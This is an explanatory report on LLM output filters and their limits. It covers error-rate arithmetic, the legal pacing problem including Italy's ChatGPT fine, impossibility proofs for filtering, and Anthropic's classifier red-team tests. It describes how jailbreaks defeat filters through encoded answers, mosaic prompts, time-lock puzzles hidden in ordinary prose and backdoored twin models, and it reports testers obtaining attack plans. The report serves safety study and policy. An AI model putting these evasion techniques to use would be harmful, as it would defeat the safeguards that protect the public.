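# Output filters, quick fixes and whether regulation can keep pace with large language models

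## What output filters are and what it means for law to keep pace

A large language model (LLM) is a program trained on very large amounts of text to predict the next piece of text, which enables it to answer questions, write prose and produce computer code. ChatGPT, which the American company OpenAI launched in November 2022, is the best-known product of this kind. An output filter is a separate program that checks the model's output and blocks or replaces anything it classes as forbidden.

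An output filter is one kind of post-hoc fix (pejoratively, a band-aid), which is any safety measure that a company adds after training without changing the model's abilities. Other examples are changing the model's instructions and switching off a feature. Companies often respond to a public failure with such a fix. Engineers disagree about how safe these fixes can make a product that people use for almost anything, while lawyers and legislators disagree about whether public rules can come in time to help.

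### One request and the safeguards around it

Suppose someone asks a chatbot which household cleaning products are dangerous to mix. Nearly everyone who asks this wants to avoid an accident, but a few may want to cause harm, and they can ask in exactly the same words.

The first safeguard, filtering the training data, was applied months before the question arrived. Developers train a model on text from the web, often hundreds of terabytes of it, and can remove material beforehand. *Controlling Large Language Model Outputs* (Ji, Goldstein and Lohn, 2023), a primer from Georgetown University, cites a study in which filtering made one model less likely to produce harmful text but also worse on standard benchmarks, and warns that crude filtering can erase dialects and marginalise some groups. Warnings about cleaning products are also common on the web, and if a developer removed all of them,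 the model could not give the warning.

Refusal training comes next, also before anyone uses the model, and trains the model itself to decline certain requests. The usual method is reinforcement learning with human feedback. People rank sample answers, a second model learns to predict those rankings as a score, and the developer adjusts the LLM over many rounds so that its answers score higher. Anthropic developed a variant, Constitutional AI, in which a model evaluates and revises answers against a written list of principles, so the developer needs far fewer human rankings.

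When the user submits a request, an input filter scores it. Most modern filters are classifiers, which are models trained on labelled examples to sort text into classes such as allowed and forbidden. If the score passes a threshold, the user gets a warning or a refusal and the LLM never receives the request. Otherwise, the software combines the request with the operator's instructions, which are hidden from the user and set out the chatbot's role and the subjects it should avoid. The operator may be the company that trained the model or a business that rents access to it.

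The model then produces an answer, which the output filter scores. The filter can let the answer through, flag it for review or cut part of it. Timing is a problem because many chatbots display text while the model is still generating it. Ji and colleagues cite a user of Bing Chat who complained in February 2023 that the chatbot kept removing its own messages after reconsidering them.

Account monitoring works over days instead of seconds. Companies combine automated detection, human moderators and reports from users, and they can suspend an account whose requests form a suspicious pattern even if each request looked harmless.

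Hidden instructions, input filters, output filters and account monitoring are post-hoc fixes, but selecting training data is not, because it affects what the model learns. Refusal training is a borderline case because it mostly changes how the model tends to behave and leaves much of what it has learned in place, but it also alters the model's parameters (the numbers that training sets), so a company cannot add it without training the model again.

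Post-hoc methods are appealing partly because they avoid retraining the model. Training a leading model took thousands of specialised chips and hundreds of millions of dollars, according to Ji and colleagues in 2023, while an operator can rewrite a hidden instruction in minutes and reverse the change the next day if customers complain. Developers are also wary of anything that makes the model perform worse, especially when another technique is available. Filters can also be reused, as with OpenAI's moderation classifier, which outside developers can attach to their own products.

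People have to label the harmful examples from which a classifier learns, and the primer describes this work as often damaging to their mental health. The primer also calls the tools "more like sledgehammers than scalpels". A control against violent content, for example, may leave a model unable to describe the plot of an R-rated film. Most important for this report, the model can still produce the forbidden text, so safety depends on how often the filter is wrong.

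### What an error rate means

A filter produces a false positive when it blocks a permitted request or answer, and a false negative when it lets a forbidden one through. Low rates of both errors can still be misleading, because harmful requests are rare.

Take 100 million requests, of which 1,000 are harmful. Let the filter catch 99.5% of the harmful ones and wrongly block 0.1% of the rest. (These rates are invented for the arithmetic; measured ones vary a great deal with the attack.)

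| | Harmful requests | Innocent requests |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked | 995 | 99,999 |
| Let through | 5 | 99,899,001 |
| Total | 1,000 | 99,999,000 |

The filter misses 5 harmful requests and blocks about 100,000 harmless ones. Fewer than one in a hundred of the requests it blocks are harmful. Overall accuracy is not a useful measure here, because this filter is right 99.9% of the time, while a filter that blocked nothing would be right 99.999% of the time. For even half of the blocks to be correct, the false positive rate would have to fall a hundredfold, to about one in 100,000 harmless requests.

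A company can trade one error for the other by moving the threshold. A stricter setting catches more harmful requests but annoys more innocent users. False positives affect customers, who complain or leave, while a false negative may injure someone who has never used the product. A company that listens only to its customers will therefore tend to set the threshold too loosely from the public's point of view, which is one reason to ask what regulation could add.

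Whether five misses are too many depends on what gets through. Five insults are a nuisance, but five usable sets of instructions for a weapon could be a disaster. "Reliably safe" has a definite meaning only once someone has stated the tolerable error rate, the use and the adversary. The adversary matters most, because the example so far has assumed that people send each harmful request once and give up if it is blocked.

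### The patient attacker

People who want forbidden material try again. The name for a way of asking that gets past the safeguards is a jailbreak. If each try succeeds with probability *p*, and the tries are independent of one another, the chance of at least one success in *n* tries is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

With the example's 0.5% miss rate, the chance of at least one miss passes 50% at the 139th try and 95% at the 598th. With a filter ten times better, which misses 0.05%, the chance passes 50% at the 1,386th try. That is more work for a person typing but very little for a script. Lowering the miss rate proportionally increases the number of tries needed, but it never brings the chance to zero.

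Real tries are not independent, which can help or hinder an attacker. Sending the same text to the same classifier twice usually gives the same verdict, so repetition alone gains nothing. Account monitoring can also end the series early. An attacker who loses an account after 20 refusals cannot reach try 139 from that account.

But attackers can learn something about what triggered a refusal and avoid that trigger on the next attempt. If each failure raised the chance of success on the next try by just 0.05 percentage points, the attacker would have an even chance of having succeeded by the 44th try. A universal jailbreak, which works across a whole class of requests, can also be reused and shared, so later users need only one try.

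Stacked safeguards raise the same difficulty. If an input filter and an output filter each miss 5% of harmful material and their errors are independent, together they miss 0.25%. If the same disguise fools both, they still miss 5%. Companies that add layers are counting on the 0.25% figure, but two classifiers trained on similar examples may well miss closer to 5%.

Ji and colleagues say that screening prompts can serve as a basic defence where users mean no harm, and that the success of any control often depends on how dedicated the user is. More recently, Kornbluh (2026) gave a second-hand report of a test in an opinion essay, *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI*. Investigators for the US Government Accountability Office reportedly posed as attackers and got four leading chatbots to produce workable plans for a bombing and for an attack on the power grid, each in less than 12 hours.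 The hours needed to get past a filter are arguably a more useful measure than its miss rate per request, because they reflect the attacker's effort as well as the filter's performance.

### The pacing problem

Companies patch jailbreaks, and attackers adapt to the patches. Ji and colleagues call this a pacing problem, meaning that developers must test their controls while the models' capabilities keep advancing. Legal scholars use the same phrase more broadly, for when a technology changes faster than the law that governs it.

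David Collingridge, who worked on technology policy at the University of Aston, described the underlying problem in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. While a technology is young, a government can easily change its course, but nobody yet knows what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, firms and users depend on the technology, and changing it has become slow and expensive.

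Genus and Stirling (2018), in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, found that the literature on responsible innovation engages with Collingridge's work less deeply than the number of citations suggests. This matters here because Collingridge thought control was still possible, and he recommended choices that are easy to correct when they turn out to be wrong. By that standard, a filter has some merit because a company can change it at any time, while publishing a model's parameters for anyone to download does badly because nobody can recall the copies.

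Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, argues in *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and the Law* (2011) that technology is accelerating while legal oversight is, if anything, slowing down. Legislatures are gridlocked, rulemaking has ossified and courts take years. As a result, some problems fall under obsolete rules and others under no meaningful oversight.

One of his examples is the Delaney Clause, a 1958 US provision that banned any food additive found to cause cancer in animals. Scientists soon had evidence that about half of all chemicals do so at very high doses. Regulators tried to exempt trivial risks, but the courts refused to let them, and Congress didn't update the statute until 1996. The drafters had written the science of their day into the law. Andrew Askland makes the same point about privacy rules in his introduction to *The Growing Gap Between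 Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight* (Marchant, Allenby and Herkert, 2011), where he says that such rules often address an earlier state of the technology.

Marchant's evidence of a lag consists largely of cases he calls anecdotal and statements by experts in nanotechnology and the life sciences. It shows that law can fall decades behind, but not how often this happens or that it is inevitable.

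The fullest recent account of this problem in AI is a New York Times report of September 2026, based on interviews with more than 20 lawmakers, technologists and policy experts. It also ran in The Indian Express as *As AI accelerates, governments are increasingly being left behind*. The report concludes that AI has made the gap between policymaking and technology one of the widest ever. "Governments consider things in time scales of years, not weeks or months," the British member of Parliament Darren Jones told the Times. The report also gives an example of Collingridge's missing knowledge. The European Commission proposed its AI Act in early 2021, some 18 months before ChatGPT, with matters such as facial recognition in mind, and lawmakers then had to revise the text for general-purpose systems.

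The interviews support the judgement "one of the widest ever", but no measurement does. The American episode in the report also fits Marchant's theory less well than it first appears. In April 2026 Anthropic warned that its model Mythos was too dangerous for public release, and Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte quickly drafted a bill to require safety testing. Five months later it had not come to a vote. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a commentary on the same reporting, adds that the chairman of the responsible House committee expected no vote before the following year. According to the report, the bill was held up by the approaching midterm elections, corporate lobbying, quarrels over details and reluctance to regulate an industry that President Trump wanted to keep free of rules. A faster procedure would not remove most of those obstacles. Part of what people call the pacing problem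 is disagreement about whether to regulate.

Tee Wee Ang, a specialist in the ethics of technology at UNESCO, told Arab News' *Frankly Speaking* that it is premature to conclude that governments have lost the race. He counts standards, regulatory guidance, impact assessments and institutional capacity as governance too, and he thinks UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics is more adaptable because it is non-binding. His point about flexibility is fair, but it doesn't address what happens when a company ignores the recommendation.

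### Law that already applies: Italy and ChatGPT

A stronger reply to the pacing problem is that much law needs no updating. Rules on liability, consumer protection and personal data are written in general terms. A duty to compensate people for injuries caused by negligence, or a ban on misleading customers, covers a chatbot from the day of its release, even though no legislator had chatbots in mind. On this view, people looking for a special AI statute overlook the law already in force.

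The best-known test of this view came in Italy. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) had applied since 2018. OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and on 20 March 2023 a data breach let some users see the titles of other users' conversations, according to PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed*. The Italian data protection authority, the Garante, imposed an emergency ban in response. The timeline in Digital Policy Alert's *Italian court cancelled EUR 15 million Italian Data Protection Authority fine* begins on 30 March, ten days after the breach and 120 days after the launch. A parliament would have been unlikely to write, debate and pass a chatbot law in that time.

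The Garante did not adopt its final decision until 2 November 2024, 19 months after the ban, and announced it on 20 December. It fined OpenAI €15 million, and Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With First AI GDPR Fine by Italian Privacy Body* (2024) reported that this was the first fine under the GDPR for generative AI. The authority alleged that OpenAI had failed to notify it of the breach and had no legal basis for using personal data to train its models. It also objected to the privacy policy and the lack of age checks, according to the law firm ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order*. The decision also required OpenAI to run a six-month information campaign in the Italian media.

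The Court of Rome suspended the decision imposing the fine on 21 March 2025 and annulled it on 18 March 2026. Of OpenAI's ten grounds of appeal, the court considered only the first, which concerned competence. It held that this ground was sound and covered all the others. Under the GDPR, the lead authority in cross-border cases is that of the country where a company has its main EU establishment. OpenAI had no establishment in the EU at the time of the breach, but the court still found that Italy had no right to judge the company. As PPC Land stresses, the court did not find OpenAI innocent.

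Commentators interpret the outcome differently depending on their position. WSGR's *OpenAI Prevails in Landmark Italian AI and GDPR Enforcement Case* (2026) presents it as a victory, as one would expect from a law firm writing about its own client. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) notes that the overturned fine had been the only final GDPR enforcement action of its kind in Europe, so none remains.

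The Italian case gives some support to both sides of the argument about pace. General law applied from the first day, and a regulator used it within days of a visible failure. Three years later, the case had produced no ruling on its most consequential question, whether OpenAI could lawfully train ChatGPT on personal data. General law is also limited to its subject. A data protection authority can act when a company mishandles personal data, but it has no obvious ground to step in when a filter lets through instructions for a weapon, which need not involve personal data.

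### Four dates

Arguments about whether law keeps pace often go unresolved because each side measures from a different starting point. Four dates make episodes comparable: the day the model or feature was released, the day the failure became publicly known, the day the company patched it, and the day a public body first took binding action. Patch time is the number of days from the failure becoming publicly known to the patch. Legal response time is the number of days from the failure becoming publicly known to the first binding action. Letters of concern, voluntary accords and bills that have not become law do not count as binding.

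ChatGPT was released on 30 November 2022, had a data breach on 20 March 2023 and became subject to a binding act in Italy on 30 March 2023. If the breach counts as the failure, the legal response time is ten days. If the failure was training on personal data without a legal basis, the response time could be counted from the release, which gives 120 days. A single patch date is harder to give because the Garante's complaints covered several faults, and each would need its own date.

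The comparison also somewhat favours companies, since a company can change its product on its own authority, while a public body must show that it has the power to act and may have to defend its decision in court. Speed is also not evidence that a measure will last. A patch can fail within a day of its release, and a regulator's decision can be overturned on appeal, as the Garante's fine was.

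## What has been proved about the limits of filters

The error rates in the previous section's example were invented, and in principle better engineering could lower them. In the past few years, however, computer scientists have published several proofs that, under certain conditions, they can never reach zero. Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) presented one such argument to general readers as showing that filtered systems "can never be completely safe". That is true only in a narrow sense, because each proof's relevance to a chatbot in use depends on its assumptions about the model, the filter and what counts as forbidden.

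### Forbidden meanings

Mathematicians call a question decidable if some algorithm always finishes and answers it correctly. The classic example of an undecidable question is the halting problem, which asks whether a given computer program will eventually stop or run forever. Alan Turing showed in the 1930s that it is undecidable. Suppose someone wrote a checker that always gave the right answer. A programmer could write a program that runs the checker on its own code, then runs forever if the answer is "stops" and stops if the answer is "runs forever". The checker is wrong about this program, so a checker that is always right cannot exist.

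Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2024) apply the halting problem to filters in *Position*, a conference paper on what they call the censorship of LLMs. LLMs can write programs, and a company may want to block those that do damage when run. For any program, one can write a new program that runs the original and then, if the original stops, wipes the disk. The new program is harmful exactly when the original stops, so a filter that could always tell harmful programs from harmless ones would solve the halting problem, which is impossible. Henry Rice's 1953 theorem extends this result to every non-trivial property of what a program computes.

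Turing's result concerns machines with unlimited memory. Glukhov and colleagues concede that it does not strictly apply to real computers, which are finite, and that attackers may not be able to find the cases a filter cannot decide. They cite virus detection as evidence that the problem is still hard in practice.

Their second argument covers outputs of limited length. They assume that the model can rewrite its answer in any reversible code the user specifies, and that a forbidden answer remains forbidden in code if the user can decode it. For any text a filter permits, some code would turn a forbidden answer into exactly that text. A filter that checks only the output, without access to the code, cannot detect whether the user has this code, so it is guaranteed to block everything forbidden only if it blocks every output.

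The proof is short because it relies on strong assumptions. It treats any text that could be a disguised recipe as if it were one, and every text could be one if the user can choose any code. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that real attackers usually don't know in advance which outputs the filter permits, so they need a general-purpose code. The strict result also no longer holds if the filter can examine the request as well as the answer. Still, models have some of the ability the proof assumes. In one example from the paper, GPT-4-turbo, an OpenAI model, returned unsafe answers in encrypted form, and other models did not recognise them as harmful.

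A user can also assemble a forbidden output from permitted pieces, using what the paper calls a mosaic prompt. For example, a malicious program may consist of functions that each have ordinary uses, and someone who knows how they fit together can ask for them separately. A filter would correctly pass each function, because each is harmless on its own. Even a filter that permits only two different outputs lets a user recover a forbidden text one binary digit at a time, if the model cooperates and nothing blocks the requests.

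But a mosaic only helps a user who knows how the pieces fit together. A chatbot will supply all 26 letters of the alphabet, which can be arranged into a recipe for a weapon, but only someone who already had the recipe would know how to arrange them. How much a mosaic helps an attacker therefore varies from case to case, and the argument does not provide a way to measure it.

### Puzzles that take time

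A filter that blocks any text that looks scrambled can still miss a coded request, because a harmful request can be hidden in ordinary prose. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) show this in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, which the machine learning conference ICLR accepted for 2026.

Ball and colleagues ask whether a filter that uses much less computation than the model can always tell harmful prompts from innocent ones. The filter has to use much less because a company runs it on every request. If the filter were as powerful as the model, the company could use it instead of the model, and would then have to make the filter itself safe.

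The proof uses a time-lock puzzle, which Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and David Wagner introduced in 1996 as a way to send a message into the future. The sender can make the puzzle quickly, but the recipient can solve it only after a set amount of computing. In a toy version, the sender multiplies two prime numbers, 7 and 11, to get 77. The recipient starts from 2 and squares it ten times, each time keeping only the remainder after dividing by 77. The results are 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16, 25, 9, 4 and 16, so the solution is 16.

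The sender, who knows the two primes, can skip the squaring. Squaring 2 ten times gives 2 to the power 1,024. Because 77 is 7 × 11, the sender can replace that exponent with its remainder after division by (7 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 60. The remainder is 4, and 2⁴ is 16. With primes hundreds of digits long and billions of squarings, the sender still finishes almost at once. Everyone else has to do all the squarings, and extra processors help little because each squaring uses the result of the one before. Nobody has proved that no faster way exists, but decades of experience in cryptography support that assumption.

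Ball and colleagues hide a request by using the way an LLM writes. The LLM picks each word, or part of a word, at random from a range of likely ones, using a string of random digits. The researchers replace those digits with an encrypted request and a puzzle that conceals the key, which together look just as random. The resulting text reads like any other prompt, perhaps a question about gardening. They then construct a model that recovers the digits from the text, solves the puzzle, decrypts the request and carries it out. A filter without the time to solve the puzzle can do little better than guess which prompts hide a request, so it can block them only by blocking innocent ones too.

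The theorem covers only filters that are much faster than the model, with a running time below some fixed power of the model's, such as its square root. It does not cover a filter that takes half as long to run as the model. The result is stronger if the attacker shares a secret key with the model, because then no filter that runs in a practical amount of time can detect the prompts. Ball and colleagues also prove a related barrier for filters that rewrite prompts instead of rejecting them.

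The main limitation is that the proof relies on a specially built model. It takes any LLM and constructs a second model that responds to almost all ordinary prompts in the same way but also obeys hidden ones. Ball and colleagues call this behaviour contrived, but they defend the result by citing the 2016 theft of more than $60 million from smart contracts on the Ethereum blockchain, which exploited a weakness that experts had considered a theoretical curiosity.

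The comparison is imperfect because the Ethereum weakness was already in software that people were using, whereas here somebody would have to put the weakness into the model or training would have to produce it by accident. The theorem probably matters most to a business that runs a model trained by someone else, since ordinary test prompts would almost never reveal that the model was the twin.

Ball and colleagues' second theorem is about output filters. An output filter has more information than a prompt filter because it can check the prompt and the answer together, and the theorem even allows it to run for longer than the model. They show that for any model there is a second model and a standard of harm such that the second model's answers are harmful by that standard, but no efficient filter can distinguish them from the first model's answers. This time the puzzle is in the answer, and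 it is too hard for either the model or the filter to solve. Only the standard of harm, which represents what happens when someone acts on the answer, takes the solution into account.

This result is mathematically impressive, but it is a weaker guide to practice than the theorem about prompts, because the proof constructs the standard of harm as well as the model. Ball and colleagues accept that output filters are trivial to build when harm is easy to recognise. They have in mind harder cases, such as a complex business plan that cuts costs by subtly recommending that the firm exclude certain clients. Instructions for a weapon, by contrast, are useful only if the person who asked for them can understand them, so a filter with similar knowledge could in principle recognise them too, unless the user and the model share a code.

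### When a perfect filter exists

In *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (preprint, November 2026), Amer, Kinczel and Long try to separate the rules that a filter can enforce perfectly from those it cannot. They rely mostly on old results, including Turing's and Rice's theorems, but their own result is more useful to a legislator than a bare statement that perfect filtering is impossible.

In this proof, a policy is a set of forbidden texts. A guard is any program, possibly an LLM, that takes a prompt and an output, always finishes, and either blocks the output or passes it. An exact guard blocks every forbidden output and passes every permitted one. Meeting only one of these requirements is easy, since a guard can block everything or pass everything. The theorem is that, for a generator that can produce any finite text, an exact guard exists if and only if the policy is decidable.

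One direction of the proof is simple, because an algorithm that can determine whether the policy forbids a given text can serve as the guard.

For the other direction, suppose an exact guard exists. Given any text, an algorithm can run the generator on every combination of prompt and random seed, one after another, until that text appears. The search always ends because the generator can produce every text. The algorithm then gives the guard the text and the prompt that produced it, and the guard's verdict is correct because the guard is exact. This algorithm decides the policy, so an undecidable policy cannot have an exact guard.

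Any guard for an undecidable policy misclassifies infinitely many texts. If it misclassified only finitely many, a programmer could list them and reverse the verdict on each, and the corrected guard would decide the policy, which is impossible. A guard that never lets a forbidden text through must therefore block infinitely many permitted ones.

The table applies this to particular rules.

| What the rule forbids | Decidable? | Can software enforce it exactly? |
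|---|---|---|
| Any text that contains a phrase on a list | Yes | Yes, in a single pass through the text |
| False statements of arithmetic | No | No |
| Programs that would ever perform a harmful action | No | No, if it must judge them before they run |
| Programs that perform a harmful action within a fixed number of steps | Yes | Yes, by running them for that many steps |
| Messages that would lead a perfectly obedient recipient to a harmful action | No | No |
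| A listed action, checked as the program attempts it | Yes | Yes, if the software can observe and stop every action |

A filter can enforce a list of banned phrases perfectly, but such a list captures a company's aim poorly. If the company bans any answer that names bleach and ammonia together, its chatbot can no longer warn people against mixing them, but it can still describe the same mixture in other words. A rule against answers that would lead someone to make a toxic gas is much closer to the company's aim, but whether an answer breaks that rule depends on the answer's effect.

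The theorem is easy to overstate. The result about messages assumes a recipient who carries out any instructions perfectly, with unlimited time and memory. As Amer and colleagues note, it is not a theorem about persuasion, and it would apply to a person only if that person followed instructions in this way. The result about truth is also limited, because it concerns arithmetic with both addition and multiplication. An algorithm can decide every statement that uses addition alone.

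The last row of the table describes a monitor. A guard has to classify a program before anyone runs it, while a monitor checks each action as the program is about to take it. Nobody can always tell from a program's text whether it will ever delete a file, but a monitor can stop the program when it tries to. This works only if someone has listed the harmful actions in advance and the monitor can observe and stop every action. A monitor has no advantage when the harmful act is delivering a text, because it must then classify the text, which brings back the original problem. Monitors are therefore more relevant to agents, which use tools to act, than to chatbots that only answer.

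### From "imperfect" to "useless"

Amer and colleagues give several reasons not to conclude from these theorems that filters do not work.

Real chatbots stop at some maximum length, so the number of possible outputs is finite. In principle, an exact guard therefore exists for any fixed set of forbidden texts, in the form of a table with the right verdict for each possible output. This is consistent with the argument about codes, in which whether a text is forbidden depends on what the user can decode. The table would be too large to be of practical use, since a hundred words from a vocabulary of 50,000 can form about 10⁴⁷⁰ sequences. This result and the proof that no perfect filter exists for an ideal chatbot are about equally remote from engineering.

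More important, a guard can be wrong about infinitely many texts and still be wrong very rarely. Suppose a chatbot produces texts with fixed frequencies. Some finite collection of texts then accounts for more than 99.9% of what it writes. A guard that passes the permitted texts in that collection and blocks everything else never lets a forbidden text through, and the chance that it blocks a permitted one is below 0.1%. Such a guard exists for every policy, decidable or not, so the theorem sets no minimum for the average error. Building the guard, however, requires sorting the collection into permitted and forbidden texts, and for an undecidable policy no single algorithm can do that for every collection.

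A low average error can still be a poor guide to safety, because attackers do not choose their prompts at random. Amer and colleagues give a simple lower bound. If a fraction α of uses come from an attacker, who gets a forbidden output past the guard with probability σ, and each success causes a loss of at least λ, then the expected loss per use is at least

α × σ × λ.

If α is one in a million, σ is one in ten and λ is $100 million (all invented values), the expected loss is $10 per use, or $1 billion over 100 million uses, however low the average error is. This bound applies to decidable policies too, so it doesn't depend on the impossibility theorems. Applying it requires a value for σ, which can only come from attacks on real filters.

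### Where the judgment should be

Ball and colleagues go beyond their mathematics to argue that, because external filters fail, an AI system's intelligence cannot be separated from its judgment, and safety cannot come from filters that have no access to the model's internal workings. They use this argument against a proposal by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues to use a "Scientist AI", which would explain the world but pursue no goals, as a guardrail for more dangerous systems. Bengio's group accepts that the guardrail must be as intelligent as the system it oversees, and Ball and colleagues ask why anyone would then use the untrusted system at all.

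A proof that external filters that use little compute fail for some models does not show that building judgment into a model would succeed. Refusal training is the most familiar attempt to build in judgment, and jailbreaks defeat it as well.

The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI safety is not a model property* that looking inside the model is mostly a mistake when the danger is misuse. Their main example is phishing, in which a criminal sends an email that tricks the recipient into opening a harmful link or attachment. They point out that "phishing emails are just regular emails!" The malicious part is the linked page or the attachment, which the model never has access to. Only a model that refused to write emails could be guaranteed never to help with phishing. Similarly, someone trying to make a biological weapon would mostly ask questions about ordinary biology.

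They would therefore put the main defences where attacks arrive. Email scanners and lists of malicious web addresses work against phishing whether a person or an LLM wrote the message. They also think it is much easier to identify misuse afterwards from an account's whole history, which may contain hundreds of requests, than to judge each request as it comes in. This fits with traditional safety engineering, which *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) describes as assessing a system in its context of use. For a self-driving car, that context includes the road layout, speed limits and weather.

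Narayanan and Kapoor allow some exceptions, such as sexual images of children, which are harmful however they are used. They originally included intimate images made without consent, but withdrew that example after a reader pointed out that a model cannot detect whether the person depicted agreed. A developer can block all nude images and accept losing the legitimate ones, but blocking all emails would be hard to justify. Cullen (2024) replied in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* that some safeguards belong in the model and others in the surrounding system or the place of use, and that blanket statements excluding either are unhelpful.

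The two positions conflict less than they appear to. The filter in the theorem about prompts lacks computing time, while the filter in the phishing example lacks facts about the world, which more computing cannot supply. Even a model with excellent judgment cannot know what is behind a link that the criminal will add later. An email scanner can check the link, and the theorems about prompts and outputs do not apply to such a scanner.

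Narayanan and Kapoor have the better argument for everyday misuse of this kind. Their argument is weaker when the text itself is the main hazard and there is no later defence against its misuse. They reply that information about pathogens is already on the internet and that the hard part is the laboratory work, but how much a model can help with that work depends on the model, and they wrote in March 2024.

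### How to write the rule

Whether a company can obey an order never to output X depends on how the law defines X. If X is a list of phrases, or of actions that the company can observe and stop, the company can comply exactly. If the law defines X by its meaning or effect, for example as "instructions that would help someone cause serious harm", the company cannot guarantee compliance by inspecting outputs unless it also blocks a great deal that the law permits. Every company that offers a useful general-purpose chatbot is then likely to be in breach at some point, and which ones are penalised depends largely on whom the regulator chooses to pursue.

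Amer and colleagues recommend that such a rule should instead set a tolerated error rate for a specified use and adversary, and identify who reviews the filter's mistakes. To use illustrative figures, the rule might require that a chatbot release a certain class of instructions no more than once in ten million ordinary conversations, and that nine out of ten teams of skilled testers fail to obtain them within 200 hours. A regulator could test whether a company met this standard and tighten the figures as filters improved.

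The Delaney Clause shows the danger of zero-tolerance rules. It banned any food additive that caused cancer in animals, so regulators could not legally exempt even trivial risks.

The rule should also count what the filter blocks by mistake. Amer and colleagues stress that excessive blocking cannot be presumed harmless, because a filter may withhold a warning or remedy that someone needs. A rule that counted only the forbidden outputs that got through would reward a company whose chatbot refused to tell a parent which cleaning products are dangerous to mix.

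An absolute prohibition can still make sense as a rule about liability. A court can order a company to compensate everyone its product injures without assuming that the company could have prevented every injury. But if a chatbot must never give a dangerous answer before it can be sold, no general-purpose product could be shown to qualify. Legislators may be reluctant to say in public how many dangerous answers they would tolerate, but real filters will let some through whether or not the law sets a limit.

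## How filters have performed in tests

Companies, universities and governments have attacked real systems to measure how often a determined attacker gets a forbidden output past the filter. The previous section's expected-loss formula was missing this figure. Anthropic reported that its filters stopped more than 95% of attacks, but US government investigators got past the safeguards of all four chatbots they tried, including Anthropic's, in less than 12 hours each. Both results can be true because the testers used different methods and asked about different subjects.

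### Training a filter from a written list

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes two filters, one for requests and one for answers, that Anthropic built to stop its chatbot Claude from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The researchers worried most about universal jailbreaks, tricks that work on many different questions, because a person without scientific training would need correct, detailed help with many steps.

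Training starts with a list of permitted and forbidden content, written in ordinary English, which Anthropic calls a constitution. In the version for chemical weapons, the permitted entries include listing common medications and explaining high-school chemistry. The forbidden entries include purifying restricted chemicals and scaling up their production. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic's post for general readers, says the filter should allow recipes for mustard but not for mustard gas. Sharma and colleagues consider the permitted entries essential for keeping the filter from refusing too much harmless chemistry.

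An LLM without refusal training then writes requests in every category on the list, along with harmful and harmless answers. Software translates and rewords these examples and rewrites some in the style of known jailbreaks, while another LLM invents new attacks. Contractors supply ordinary requests so that the classifiers also learn what innocent users ask. Because an LLM writes the harmful examples, people do less of the distressing labelling work. When a new danger appears, the researchers can edit the list and generate new examples instead of collecting them by hand.

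The output classifier has to work while the chatbot is still writing. After each token (a word or part of a word), it estimates the probability that the complete answer will turn out to be harmful. Call these estimates *q*₁, *q*₂ and so on. The score after *t* tokens is the highest estimate so far:

*p*ₜ = max(*q*₁, *q*₂, …, *q*ₜ).

The system cuts off the answer when the score passes a threshold. If the threshold is 50% and the first four estimates are 2%, 5%, 60% and 30%, the answer stops at the third token. The score is the highest estimate so far because stopping is final, so harmless sentences that would have come later cannot make up for a suspicious one.

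### Prepared attacks and human attackers

Anthropic first tested a prototype by inviting 405 people to try to get answers to ten forbidden questions. It reached them through HackerOne, which runs programmes that pay outsiders to find security flaws, and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. About 183 people actively took part over two months. Sharma and colleagues estimate that these participants spent 4,720 hours in total, with a 90% confidence interval from 3,242 to 7,417.

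The participants filed 113 reports of jailbreaks. None answered all ten questions with even half the detail that an unguarded model gives, although nine answered more than six questions at that level. One report looked like a universal jailbreak until Anthropic traced it to a programming error that had let some text through after the output filter flagged it. Many of the best reports exploited the automatic grading more than any weakness in the filters, so their answers were probably less useful than their scores suggest.

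The prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai. That rate is too high for a commercial chatbot, so the test mainly showed that a very strict filter is hard to bypass.

Willison (2025) was disappointed that only a universal jailbreak counted as success, since an attack that answered some of the questions would also reveal a worrying gap. Sharma and colleagues defend their criterion with a simple model. The most successful participant got fully detailed answers to six of the ten questions. If an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step of a process, and the steps are independent, the chance of succeeding at ten steps in a row is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. This assumes that the attacker has no other source of help, but someone who gets six answers from a chatbot may find some of the other four in a textbook.

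Sharma and colleagues also used a sample of the participants' prompts to compare the layers of protection. About 14% of the prompts succeeded against Claude with refusal training alone. The input filter reduced this to 2%, and adding the output filter reduced it to 0.5%. The output filter therefore caught about three quarters of the prompts that the input filter had missed. This is useful, but one might expect a layer that fails independently of the others to catch about 95%.

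To improve the filters, the researchers lengthened the list of permitted content, reset the thresholds and limited the subject to chemical weapons. They then tried 10,000 machine-generated jailbreak prompts, and the filters cut the success rate from 86% to 4.4%. In a random sample of 5,000 real conversations, the filters raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, which was not statistically significant. The increase was more noticeable on chemistry questions. The filters added 23.7% to the cost of running the model.

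The 4.4% figure comes from attacks prepared in advance, but a human attacker can learn from each refusal. From 3 to 10 February 2025, Anthropic let the public attack a version of Claude behind the new filters. According to Anthropic, 339 people spent about 3,700 hours trying to get it to answer eight questions. Nobody got through all eight in the first five days. Four participants did so on the sixth and seventh days, one of them with a universal jailbreak, and Anthropic paid them $55,000 in total.

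Anthropic points out that the challenge helped the attackers in two ways. An automatic grader told them whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a real poisoner would have to find out by trying the instructions. Anthropic also left the filters unchanged all week, though it could update a deployed product as soon as it noticed an attack. Both points are fair, but a well-funded group could spend far more than 3,700 hours and would have no reason to report what it found.

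### What the successor changed

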